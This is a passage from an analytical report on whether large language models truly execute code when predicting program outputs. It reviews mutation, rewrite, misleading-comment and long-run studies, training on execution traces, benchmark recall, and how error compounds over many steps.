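Even if we grant step 3, step 5 doesn't establish how far the models generalise. A model that handles one changed symbol generalises at least that far. Supporting "strong generalization" in a wider sense would require a measure of how far the programs were from the training data, which a preference between two programs doesn't provide.

A correct output also doesn't prove that the model reached it by correct steps. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026), which proposes a training method, points out that if training checks only the final answer, any reasoning that reaches the right answer earns full credit. The same is true of a test that grades only the final answer. This matters most for programs that return True or False, where a random guess is right half the time, and much less for programs that return a list of several numbers.

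### New arrangements of familiar parts

The way Yang and colleagues built the random programs gives the small-shift reading more support. The programs are 4 to 24 lines long, and the numbers written into them are all between -1 and 5. Each input is a list of three to five whole numbers from 0 to 5, so there are only 6³ + 6⁴ + 6⁵ = 9,288 possible inputs. The researchers chose simple operations so that few programs would crash. In Python these become loops, conditionals, `append`, `pop` and the like, which are common in any model's training data. The contest programs are larger, but the longest run executes 1,000 bytecode operations, the small instructions into which Python translates a program, and a single line of code usually needs several of them.

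Little about the programs is unfamiliar except their arrangement. None of them tests a model on large numbers, long lists, unusual libraries or thousands of steps.

One reply is that arranging known parts in new ways is what many people mean by generalising. A pupil who has learned long multiplication can multiply two six-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before, and we count that as generalising even though every digit is familiar. Yang and colleagues say that their mutations test whether a model can combine its reasoning about individual statements in new ways, unlike edits that a model should ignore, such as changed names in a maths problem. Learning the parts doesn't guarantee this ability. The small models that Zhao and colleagues trained on pairs of letter operations almost always failed on the one pair they had never seen, though they had learned both of its operations.

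The fall in reversion is even harder to explain on the small-shift reading. DeepSeek-Coder-33B gave the original program's output for 54% of the mutated list functions, while o3-mini never did. If closeness to familiar code made the mutants easy, they should have been easy for the older model too. Closeness makes a mutant hard, because the nearest familiar program is the original, and its output is the wrong answer. A model can only succeed by responding to the changed symbol and working out what follows from it. The difference between the two generations of models looks like an improvement in following code.

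The small-shift reading therefore gives good reason not to extend the result to code that is longer, stranger or subject to other rules. It is a much less convincing argument that the reasoning models aren't executing these short programs at all.

### Practice at predicting outputs

One explanation for near-perfect scores is that the models were trained on this kind of task. Output prediction is well suited to training because developers can produce millions of practice programs, run them to get the right answers, and mark the model's predictions automatically.

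Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked at DeepSeek, showed how to do this on a large scale in *CODEI/O*. They collected about 810,000 files of code and had DeepSeek-V2.5, a traditional model, rewrite them as self-contained functions, each with a small program to generate inputs. They then ran the functions to get the true outputs. After filtering, they had 3.5 million problems based on about 455,000 functions. Half involved predicting the output from a given input, and half involved finding an input that would produce a given output. DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote out its reasoning for each problem in plain language, and the researchers trained other models on these explanations. Only about half of the explanations ended in the right answer, but leaving out the wrong ones made the trained models worse.

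This training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score for output prediction on CRUXEval from 60.0% to 64.9%. A version of the training in which DeepSeek-V2.5 retried problems it had missed raised the score to 67.9%. The training also helped with tasks that involve no code. On DROP, a test of questions about passages of text, the score rose from 70.7% to 76.4%, and the average over all the tests rose from 54.8% to 57.2%. Training on a larger amount of ordinary Python code left the average at 54.8%. These results count against a narrow version of the trained-task reading, in which practice at predicting outputs teaches nothing else.

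At least one of the reasoning models in the experiment, DeepSeek's R1, was trained in this way. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 15,000 logic questions among the data for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made some of them from competitive programming problems and their test cases, using the method of Li and colleagues. This makes R1's score of 99% on LeetCode contest solutions less surprising. DeepSeek doesn't say how many of the 15,000 were of this type, or how many asked for outputs rather than inputs. Alibaba and OpenAI have not published the training data for QwQ-32B and o3-mini, so there is no public evidence on whether they were trained in this way.

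Newer models are more likely to have had such practice, because researchers have published several more recipes for it:

- *CodeReasoner* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that, after this kind of training, beat GPT-4o-mini by 16% on average. It beat GPT-4o at predicting inputs but not at predicting outputs.
- *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) rewards a model with +1 for the exact output of a contest solution and -1 for anything else.
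- *ExecVerify* (2026) uses 60,000 synthetic examples and also rewards correct answers to questions about the run itself, such as which line comes next. A model can still earn credit there for steps that contradict each other, as *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

### Training on execution traces

Meta trained its Code World Model on something more detailed than outputs. A trace is the sequence of steps a run goes through, and Meta recorded traces for more than 120 million Python functions. For the short function at the start of this report, which turns `"hi"` into `"bhihia"`, the record would contain roughly this:

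| Variables before the line | Line executed |
|---|---|
| `s = "hi"` | `s = s + s` |
| `s = "hihi"` | `return "b" + s + "a"` |
| returned value: `"bhihia"` | |

The model learns to continue such records, which requires computing what each line does to the variables. When it wrote out full traces for CRUXEval functions, about 97% of the program states (the values of the variables at one moment) and 88% of the final outputs were exactly right. A language model can therefore learn to execute short programs step by step, which makes the general-procedure reading more plausible. But this model learned it from a vast number of examples of that same task.

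Meta trained smaller models with 8 billion parameters to find out what the traces contributed. These models shared the first 6 trillion tokens of training and differed in the last trillion. The table compares two of them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from software projects, which a model has to fix by editing the code until the project's tests pass.

| Test | Without traces | With traces |
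|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, predicting the output | 44.6% | 73.9% |
| CRUXEval, predicting an input | 45.8% | 51.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 18.6% | 18.4% |

Output prediction improved by 29 points, but bug-fixing did not improve. Input prediction improved by only about 6 points, which is perhaps more telling because it uses the same functions as output prediction. Traces run from input to output, and the model improved much more in that direction than in reverse, as we would expect on the trained-task reading.

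The SWE-bench test could have missed a small real gain, because with 500 problems and a score near 18.5%, chance alone would move the score by about 2 points. Fixing a bug in a large project also requires finding the right file, using tools and understanding what the users wanted, and an 8-billion-parameter model may fail at one of those before its ability to trace code matters. The result shows that a higher output-prediction score needn't bring better software engineering, but the two may still be related in larger models.

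### Does the skill come without direct practice?

The trained-task reading would be much less convincing if reasoning models could learn to predict program outputs from training on other tasks. The evidence on whether they can is mixed.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used reinforcement learning to train two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 3,000 problems from one field at a time, then tested the models on all the fields. Scores in maths, coding and science rose even when the training came from another field. Another field was predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, using problems from Li and colleagues. The models made real progress there only if they had trained on that field, so practice at writing programs did not carry over to predicting what programs do. However, 3,000 problems is a small number compared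 with the roughly 80,000 reasoning problems used to train R1.

Results from Meta's full-sized model suggest the opposite. In its reinforcement learning stage, Meta trained it on software engineering, programming contests and maths, but not on output prediction. Its CRUXEval score when reasoning in ordinary language rose from 83.3% before this stage to 94.3% after it. Its score when writing formal traces, the skill it had practised directly, rose only from 87.3% to 87.7%. So general training in reasoning seems to have helped it predict outputs, and free-form reasoning overtook the special format. The comparison is imperfect because Meta used different generation settings for the two scores, and a third of the training batches repeated material from earlier stages, which may have preserved what the model had learned about traces.

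Meta also tested whether its model could predict if a program would ever stop, using 230 small programs. It got about 94% right when it reasoned at length, and so did Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which had no training on Meta's traces. When the models had to answer immediately, Meta's scored 37% and Alibaba's 49%. Training on traces gave no visible advantage, at least on this related task.

Direct practice raises scores, and it probably accounts for part of R1's. It is unclear whether a model needs such practice to score close to 100%. What models learn from it also seems to depend on its form, since explanations in plain language helped a little with many tasks, while traces helped a great deal with one.

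### Ceilings, settings and sample size

Near-perfect scores can also hide differences between strong models, or between easier and harder conditions for the same model. This is called a ceiling effect. All three reasoning models scored 100% on the original list functions, and the scores would have been the same even if one model could handle programs ten times as long and another was at its limit. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) similarly argues that CRUXEval's simple programs make models look better at reasoning about code than they are.

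Near a ceiling, the size of an effect also depends on whether we express it in percentage points or as a ratio of error rates. Mutating the older LeetCode programs lowered GPT-4o's score by 13 points and DeepSeek-R1's by only 3.5, which makes R1 look far more robust. But GPT-4o's error rate rose by a factor of 2.5, from 8.8% to 22.1%, while R1's rose by a factor of six, from 0.7% to 4.2%. The factor of six is rough, because 0.7% amounts to only about half a dozen wrong answers. Still, "hardly affected by mutation" is not the only fair description of R1's results.

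The different prompts and token limits also complicate comparisons between traditional and reasoning models. Yang and colleagues ran the traditional models at a low randomness setting and o3-mini at its highest effort setting. The token limit can't explain the main result, because nearly all of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's errors on mutated list functions were reversions, and an answer that breaks off halfway isn't a reversion.

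The amount of reasoning matters more. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) reports tests of three models on longer programs, with reasoning switched on and with it off or at a minimum. Reasoning added 33 to 55 points. GPT-5.6, for example, scored 75% with it and 25% without. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what it wrote before answering. Some of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini may likewise come from how much each writes rather than what each knows about code. This is compatible with the general-procedure reading, since writing out the steps is one way of executing a program. But it means we can't use the gap to measure how much the newer models had learned.

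Finally, a perfect score on a limited number of problems is compatible with a small error rate. Suppose a model gets each problem wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no errors in n problems is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a perfect score on the 336 problems about familiar list functions still allows an error rate of up to about 3/336, or 0.9%. But those problems consist of 112 functions with three inputs each, and a model that misunderstands a function will probably get it wrong for more than one input. If each function counts as one independent test, the limit is 3/112, or 2.7%. Collecting five answers to every problem doesn't lower the limit much, because they are repeated attempts at the same problem. *Evaluating Exact Output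 and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* accounts for this kind of overlap by treating all the cases that share a source program as one unit when it estimates uncertainty.

Even an error rate of 0.9% or 2.7% matters when a task requires many predictions in a row. A programmer's assistant that had to make 50 such predictions without a mistake would succeed 64% of the time at the lower rate and 26% of the time at the higher one. These rates are upper limits only for functions like the ones in the sample, and the rule of three gives no limit for other kinds of code.

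## Do the scores survive new inputs and rewritten code?

Unlike Yang and colleagues, who changed what programs compute, Spiess and colleagues modified CRUXEval problems without changing what the functions do. In one experiment they changed the inputs, and in another they rewrote the functions. Neither change should matter much to a model that executes the code, but a model that remembers published answers should do worse after either.

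### Ten new inputs for each function

The researchers generated new inputs automatically by altering each function's published input, choosing edits to suit the type of each value. They ran the function on every new input to get the true output, and set aside inputs that caused an error for a separate test. Some functions accept too few different inputs, so only 684 of the 800 had ten new inputs each. Eleven of the 14 models were small ones that anyone can download, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The other three were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, its smaller and cheaper relative GPT-5 Nano, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

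Every model got the prompt that Gu and colleagues published with CRUXEval. It contains two solved examples, then the function and the input, and an instruction to fill in the output and write nothing else. The table gives percentages for five of the models. Its last column shows the figure we would see if a model's errors fell on inputs at random.

| Model | Published input | New inputs | All ten new inputs right | All ten right, if errors were random |
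|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.40 | 33.82 | 11.84 | 0.0 |
| The same model trained on R1's reasoning | 64.91 | 62.91 | 29.68 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.78 | 96.61 | 82.75 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.12 | 79.61 | 56.14 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.10 | 99.36 | 97.16 | 93.8 |

Thirteen of the 14 models scored within three points of their original result on the new inputs, and four of those did slightly better, so these models weren't relying much on stored answers to the published problems. The remaining model, GPT-5.2, lost almost 20 points.

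The new inputs are close neighbours of the old ones, so the test says little about really strange values.

### Errors cluster by program

Spiess and colleagues also counted the functions for which a model predicted the correct output for every new input. They argue that a model that truly understands a function should be able to do this for any input. GPT-5.2 got every new input right for only 56% of the functions.

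The standard is demanding. Someone who follows code perfectly but miscopies one answer in a hundred would get ten right in a row on only 90% of functions. So the figure needs a baseline. If a model is right with probability p on each input, independently of the others, it gets all ten right with probability p¹⁰. For GPT-5.2 that is

0.796¹⁰ ≈ 0.10,

or 10%, against the 56% observed. Its errors are therefore far from independent. They cluster in particular functions.

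GPT-5.2 gave about 1,400 wrong answers to the 6,840 new problems, all in 300 of the 684 functions. On average, it got between four and five out of ten problems wrong in each of those functions. Random errors would have affected about 614 functions, with two or three in each. GPT-5 Nano's roughly 230 wrong answers also cluster, though less tightly, in 118 functions.

The errors cluster, so random slips aren't their main source, but the clustering doesn't show what is. A model that applies the wrong rule for a string operation will fail on the functions that use it, and so will a model that applies the right rule but loses track of a long string. Either model would still get some inputs right, as GPT-5.2 did on about half the inputs to the functions it had trouble with.

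### Rewritten functions

A meaning-preserving rewrite changes how a program looks but not what it computes. Spiess and colleagues used four kinds: swapping the two sides of a comparison, exchanging the branches of a conditional, turning `for` loops into `while` loops or the reverse, and inserting code that has no effect. Here is the slice function from earlier after the first three:

```python
def slice(items, start, end):
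    out = []
    i = 0
    while i < len(items):
        if not (start <= i and end > i):
            pass
        else:
            out.append(items[i])
        i += 1
    return out
```

It still returns `[30, 40, 50]` for the original example. In a separate test, they replaced the names in each function with names drawn from 50 large Python projects, favouring the most common ones. The new names look ordinary but are unrelated to the function.

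A model that relies on pattern matching fails on a mutant, but it still gets a rewritten function right if it recognises the original. A stable score on rewrites is therefore weaker evidence of execution than a stable score on mutants. A large drop on rewrites suggests that the model depended on the exact text.

| Model | Original code | Rewritten | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
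| The same model trained on R1's reasoning | 66.1 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |

GPT-5.2 again fell furthest, by 23 points. Gemini 3 Pro lost only one point to renaming and three and a half to rewriting, but its error rate on rewritten code was more than five times its rate on the originals. GPT-5 Nano's was about four times as high. Some of the increase may come from the extra work of tracking a `while` loop's counter and reading inserted code.

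Gemini 3 Pro's results are what we would expect under the general-procedure reading, or under the trained-task reading if the practice was varied. They don't support the small-shift reading, but they are only weak evidence against it, because neither the inputs nor the code changed very much. GPT-5.2 looks at first like the opposite case, a recent flagship model whose near-perfect score collapses once anything changes.

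### Why did GPT-5.2's score fall?

The pattern in GPT-5.2's scores is peculiar. It reached 99% only when the function, the input and the prompt were all exactly as published.

| What differed from the published test | GPT-5.2's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1 |
| Inputs | 79.6 |
| Structure of the code | 76.4 |
| Names in the code | 75.8 |
| Prompt | 76.2 |
| Prompt and inputs | 76.0 |

The changed prompt asked the model to pay attention to the types of values and to report any error the code would cause. It also replaced one of the two solved examples. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 scored the same on the published inputs as on the new ones, so the new inputs were no harder for it. In about 4% of the cases that GPT-5.2 had previously got right, the changed prompt led it to predict an error that wouldn't happen. These mistakes roughly account for the 3.6-point drop on new inputs, but not for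 the 23-point drop on the published ones.

Recall is the most obvious explanation for the gap, but exposure to CRUXEval alone can't account for it. OpenAI's reference page for the larger model, *GPT-5.2*, gives a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, and its page *GPT-5 nano* gives 31 May 2024. Both dates fall after CRUXEval came out, yet GPT-5 Nano showed no such gap. The recall would also have to be unusually brittle to disappear when the prompt changed. It might be if the training data included whole prompts together with their answers, for example in published logs of other models' test runs.

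Spiess and colleagues also suggest that the cheaper model, GPT-5 Nano, was more stable because it is a quantised version of GPT-5, meaning that OpenAI stores its parameters with less precision. Earlier work suggests that quantisation acts as a regulariser, discouraging a model from fitting its training data too closely. They acknowledge that this is a guess about how OpenAI built the model. It also doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro, Google's flagship, was stable, since nobody has suggested that compression is the reason.

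A simpler difference between the two OpenAI models is their default reasoning effort. Spiess and colleagues ran all three proprietary models at their default settings, because developers often do the same. The default effort is "none" for GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*, and medium for GPT-5 Nano, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*. So GPT-5 Nano, the cheaper model, probably reasoned at length before answering, while the flagship GPT-5.2 probably didn't reason at all. OpenAI advises developers who use "none" to ask the model to think or outline its steps first, but the CRUXEval prompt told it to write nothing but the answer.

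This is an inference from OpenAI's documentation, which Spiess and colleagues did not test, but the scores fit it well. In *CodeCrash*, a study of misleading code, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 17 traditional models answer the CRUXEval problems immediately, and the best two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored 71%. A newer model that also answered immediately could plausibly reach 76% to 80%. On this account, the low scores are GPT-5.2's real level without written reasoning, and the 99% on the published test needs explaining. Recall would explain it, and so would a difference in settings, if the run on the published test used reasoning and the others did not. Spiess and colleagues report default settings throughout, so recall seems more likely, but rerunning the published test at the "none" and medium settings would be an easy way to check.

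Either way, the drop suggests that a public test score can overstate a model's performance on nearly identical problems by some 20 points. GPT-5.2's 99% on CRUXEval therefore shouldn't count as a measure of its ability to predict outputs. The drop is weak evidence that models fail on new inputs when they do reason.

### When the right answer is an error

Some of the altered inputs made a function fail. The short function that turns `"hi"` into `"bhihia"`, for example, would fail if given the number 3. Doubling 3 gives 6, and Python cannot join the letter "b" to a number, so it raises a `TypeError`, the error for a value of the wrong type. CRUXEval has no such cases. Spiess and colleagues collected 834 of them and counted an answer as right if it named the correct error, repeated its message or described it recognisably.

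With the published prompt, GPT-5.2 identified 15% of the errors and Gemini 3 Pro identified 49%. For `TypeError`, the most common kind, the figures were 5% and 28%. But the prompt was a request for a value and didn't mention errors. Adding a sentence about errors and a solved example whose answer is an error changed the results greatly.

| Model | Published prompt | Told to track types | Told about errors | Told both |
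|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 72.0 | 73.5 | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8 | 15.6 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.6 | 81.9 | 98.2 | 98.9 |

A model could do well here by always predicting an error, so its score on inputs that run normally also matters. With both instructions in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro still got 99.3% of the normal new inputs right. It could distinguish the inputs that would fail from those that would not, but under the published prompt it had mostly not reported the failures. Spiess and colleagues attribute that to models following instructions too literally.

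Changing the prompt raised GPT-5.2's score on predicting crashes by 66 points, a far larger effect than any change to the inputs or the code had. The first column alone gives the false impression that GPT-5.2 can't tell when code will crash.

### A second study with much larger drops

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) reach a bleaker conclusion than Spiess and colleagues. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, they rewrote programs without changing their meaning, which they call "mutation". They applied five kinds of mutation to CRUXEval and to 479 problems from LiveCodeBench, the collection of contest solutions, making up to two variants of a program per kind. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 in the latest version of the study. Each model had to give an answer and then explain it. Most of the models were told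 when they were wrong and could try again, up to about five times.

The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench programs that three of the models got right. "Unrolling" a loop means removing its last one or two passes and writing them separately after the loop.

| Version of the program | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 100.0 | 62.6 |
| Variables renamed | 98.5 | 68.1 | 76.6 |
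| Comparisons mirrored | 81.0 | 76.0 | 58.5 |
| Branches swapped | 78.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| `for` loops turned into `while` loops | 72.4 | 55.3 | 49.1 |
| Loops unrolled | 29.0 | 29.6 | 18.4 |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models depend on surface syntax and lack stable reasoning about what programs mean. Drops of 70 points would support that conclusion, but there is reason to doubt that the drops are real.

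The last row shows that, after unrolling, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 each keep 30% of their original scores, and Qwen2.5-Coder, a far weaker model, keeps 29%. Across all nine models and both sets of programs, the share is always between 24% and 33%. If unrolling made programs harder to follow, it ought to hurt some models much more than others. We would see a roughly constant share if only about 30% of the programs had a loop that could be unrolled and the rest counted as failures. The study reports its scores as percentages of distinct programs in each benchmark, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Many programs also have no `else` branch to swap or no `for` loop to convert.

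Renaming variables is the fairest comparison, because nearly every program has a variable to rename. Most of the models scored higher after renaming, Qwen2.5-Coder by 14 points. Random names like `eAJMfVcq` are unlikely to make code clearer. However, each program had two variants, and if a model had to solve only one, the extra chance alone would raise its score.

The study's results conflict with those of Spiess and colleagues in several places. GPT-5.2 scored 86.0% on the unmodified CRUXEval functions, even with a chance to correct itself, while Spiess and colleagues reported 99%. After renaming, it scored 87.0%, while they found a fall of 23 points. This weakens the case that GPT-5.2 needs sensible variable names. It is consistent with the idea that the 99% depended on the published prompt, because with a different prompt GPT-5.2 did no better on the original functions than on the renamed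 ones.

Gemini 3's results are harder to interpret. It scored 76.8% on the unmodified CRUXEval functions, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.1% in the other study. Renaming lowered its score by 32 points on LiveCodeBench, compared with one point on CRUXEval in the other study. A denominator can't explain the renaming result, because GPT-5.2 scored 98.5% on the same programs. Something in the set-up, such as the five-minute limit on each exchange or the way the answers were read, may have lowered Gemini 3's scores even on unmodified code. That is speculation, but the 22-point gap between the two studies on unmodified code makes Gemini 3 a poor model for measuring the effect of rewriting.

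More usefully, the study checked the models' reasoning. Experts read every explanation that accompanied a correct LiveCodeBench answer, without knowing which model had written it, and judged whether it accurately described how the program ran. They rejected 55% of the explanations from Llama 3.2, a small general-purpose model, and 50% of those from Mistral 7B, but only 0.2% of those from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the strongest models.

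A model's correct explanation doesn't necessarily show how it got its answer, though. One LiveCodeBench program finds the largest product of any group of numbers from a list. For `[-4, -5, -4]`, that is 20. GPT-5.2 first answered 80, then listed the products and correctly worked out that all three numbers multiply to -80. Doing that calculation first would have corrected its answer. On its second attempt, it answered 20.

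### Misleading comments

Real code is often messier than these rewrites, with comments that are out of date or wrong. Python ignores comments, so a model that executes code should too. Lam and colleagues tested this on the same 1,279 problems from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. One version combined structural changes: neutral names, convoluted conditions and code that never runs. Others added false statements about the code, written by GPT-4o and checked by hand, as comments or as messages for the program to print. The last version added a plausible but wrong hint about the result.

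Yang and colleagues tested 17 traditional models and three reasoning models: o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The table gives scores on LiveCodeBench and the change in percentage points for each version.

| Model | Unmodified | Structure changed | False comments | False printed messages | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 traditional models, answering immediately | 54.4 | −15.5 | −16.0 | −15.0 | −17.8 |
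| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0 | −0.6 | −12.3 | −3.6 | −19.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0 | −0.2 | −5.6 | −0.6 | −28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | −1.3 | −2.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.9 | −1.0 |

Changing the code's structure hardly affected the reasoning models, which lost less than two points on CRUXEval. This agrees with what Spiess and colleagues found for Gemini 3 Pro, but is hard to reconcile with the sharp drops that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report. The traditional models lost 15.5 points when they had to answer immediately. Letting them write out their steps reduced their average loss across all the changes from 23% of the original score to 14%.

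DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B almost always overcame false hints, but o3-mini lost 28 points at high effort and 20 at low effort, even though it had never reverted on Yang and colleagues' mutated list functions. Truncated answers aren't the main cause, because o3-mini never came near its length limit at low effort. It was also able to follow the programs, since it got every one right without the hint. GPT-4o, a weaker traditional model, scored 94.4% on the unmodified programs when it wrote out its steps and 94.8% with the false hints.

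So o3-mini could execute these programs but often relied on a comment instead, a failure that tests on clean code would not reveal. Familiar functions misled GPT-4o on the mutants in much the same way.

The hints also made DeepSeek-R1 write nearly three times as much on the LiveCodeBench problems, and QwQ-32B more than twice as much. On four of the 479 problems, QwQ-32B wrote over 32,000 tokens. Lam and colleagues describe one in which it correctly worked out that the program returns -1, then came to a comment giving the result as 12. It went through the code repeatedly, trying to justify 12, and ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

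## Does accuracy hold when programs run longer and track more data?

The experiments so far used short programs with short runs. A model could get all of these right and still fail when a loop repeats a thousand times, since one mistake anywhere can make the final answer wrong.

An October 2026 study, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, tested this with 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Of these, 318 are solutions to hard LiveCodeBench problems. The others are 22 solutions from a second collection of contest problems, 30 textbook algorithms, and 30 inputs to a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The models had no tools and answered four questions about each case, each in a fresh session:

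1. What does the program print on a short input?
2. What does the same program print on an input that makes it run longer?
3. On the long input, what values do certain variables have at a set point inside a loop?
4. What values do the same variables have just after that loop ends?

### Five passes or 1,002

One of the contest programs reads a string of 0s and 1s. It takes every stretch of neighbouring digits, combines the digits from left to right with NAND (which gives 0 if both digits are 1, and 1 otherwise), and counts the stretches that come out as 1. With the variables renamed and the code condensed, it looks like this:

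```python
zeros = ones = total = 0
for bit in s:
    if bit == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
print(total)
```

The short input is `00110`, which takes five passes through the loop:

| Pass | Digit | `zeros` | `ones` | `total` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
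| 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The long input is `01` repeated 501 times, so the loop makes 1,002 passes and the program prints 251,502. Halfway through, after 501 passes, `total` is 63,250 and `ones` is 500.

A model doesn't have to go through all 1,002 passes to get this right. Because the input repeats, `ones` follows a pattern: 0, 2, 2, 2, 4, 2, 6, 2 and so on. The odd passes add 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000, and the 501 even passes add 2 each, so the total is

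(0 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,000) + 501 × 2 = 250,500 + 1,002 = 251,502.

When a program makes a thousand updates that follow a pattern, a model that spots the pattern can predict the output with a few lines of algebra instead of writing out every update. Run length is therefore only a rough guide to how hard the output is to predict.

### Scores on the longer runs

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning set to high. They tested three of these models again with reasoning off (or at its minimum, for GPT-5.6 Sol). The table shows the percentage of completed answers that were right.

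| Model and reasoning setting | Short input | Long input | Inside the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
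| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All four models were less accurate on longer runs, and the weaker models' accuracy fell more. Qwen3.8-27B was 11 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on short inputs and 33 points behind on long ones.

Questions about variables accounted for a large share of the 33 to 55 points that the models lost overall with reasoning off. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol kept half its score on short inputs but only about an eighth of its score on questions about variables inside the loop, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got one of those 400 questions right. We would expect this if the models keep track of variables by writing down their values.

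For the Python programs, the researchers also paired each model's answers to the short and long inputs. Of 2,397 pairs, 528 went from right on the short input to wrong on the long one and 147 went from wrong to right, lowering accuracy by 16 percentage points. With reasoning on, 339 answers turned wrong and 26 turned right, compared with 189 and 121 with reasoning off. The results with reasoning off look more like guesswork than like a procedure that breaks down on longer runs.

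The researchers warn that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. A longer input can also send the program down different branches, produce bigger numbers and require a longer answer. The questions about variables change even more, because the code stops at a checkpoint and the model has to give several values in a set format and get them all right.

### What compounding error predicts

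Even a very reliable procedure will often fail on a long run. Suppose a model executes each step correctly with probability a, independently of the other steps, and never catches its own mistakes. It then gets n steps right with probability aⁿ. For 1,000 steps,

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

If errors are independent and any one of them makes the final answer wrong, a model with 99.9% accuracy per step would get 37% of 1,000-step runs right, and one with 99.99% would get 90%. Both would score above 99% on five-step runs. Near-perfect scores on short programs are therefore very weak evidence of how a model will do on long ones.

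However, the scores in the table don't fit this simple account. Suppose every program made five passes on the short input and 1,002 on the long one, as the NAND program does. To score 77% on the long inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol would need an accuracy of about 99.97% per pass. At that accuracy, it should have got 99.9% of the short inputs right, but it got 93%. Something other than the number of steps must have caused most of its errors on short inputs.

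The formula also predicts the effect of doubling the length. If a model gets a run right with probability q, it gets a run twice as long right with probability q². The odds of an error then rise by a factor of

[(1 − q²)/q²] ÷ [(1 − q)/q] = 1 + 1/q,

which is never less than 2. In an exploratory analysis of 8,721 answers about Python programs, the researchers estimated this factor at 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.11. They compared programs within each of the four kinds of question, and adjusted for the model and for the amount of data the program held at its peak. Doubling that amount of data had no clear effect either. It multiplied the odds of an error by 1.02, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.09.

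This analysis compares different programs, and a step in one may be much harder than a step in another, which would make a real effect of length harder to detect. Still, 1.05 is far below 2. Perhaps the models often answer without executing every step, as they could in the NAND example. Or perhaps they fail mainly on particular programs, regardless of length, as GPT-5.2's errors on CRUXEval clustered in particular functions.

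### Slips or a failure to generalise?

A model that does worse on long runs may still have a general procedure that it executes imperfectly, just as people who know long multiplication still make mistakes on 20-digit numbers. But the same scores could come from a model that handles the lengths common in its training data and has no method for longer runs.

The pattern of errors could help distinguish occasional slips from the lack of a general procedure. Slips should occur at scattered points, change from one attempt to the next, and involve operations that the model gets right elsewhere. Accuracy should fall smoothly with length, and a calculator should help. A model with no general procedure should instead fail abruptly beyond some length, make the same mistake on every attempt, or stop following the code and guess. An abrupt fall isn't conclusive, though, because a limit on answer length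 would also cause one. The checkpoint experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, since the researchers kept only one answer per question and couldn't tell which answers had reached the length limit.

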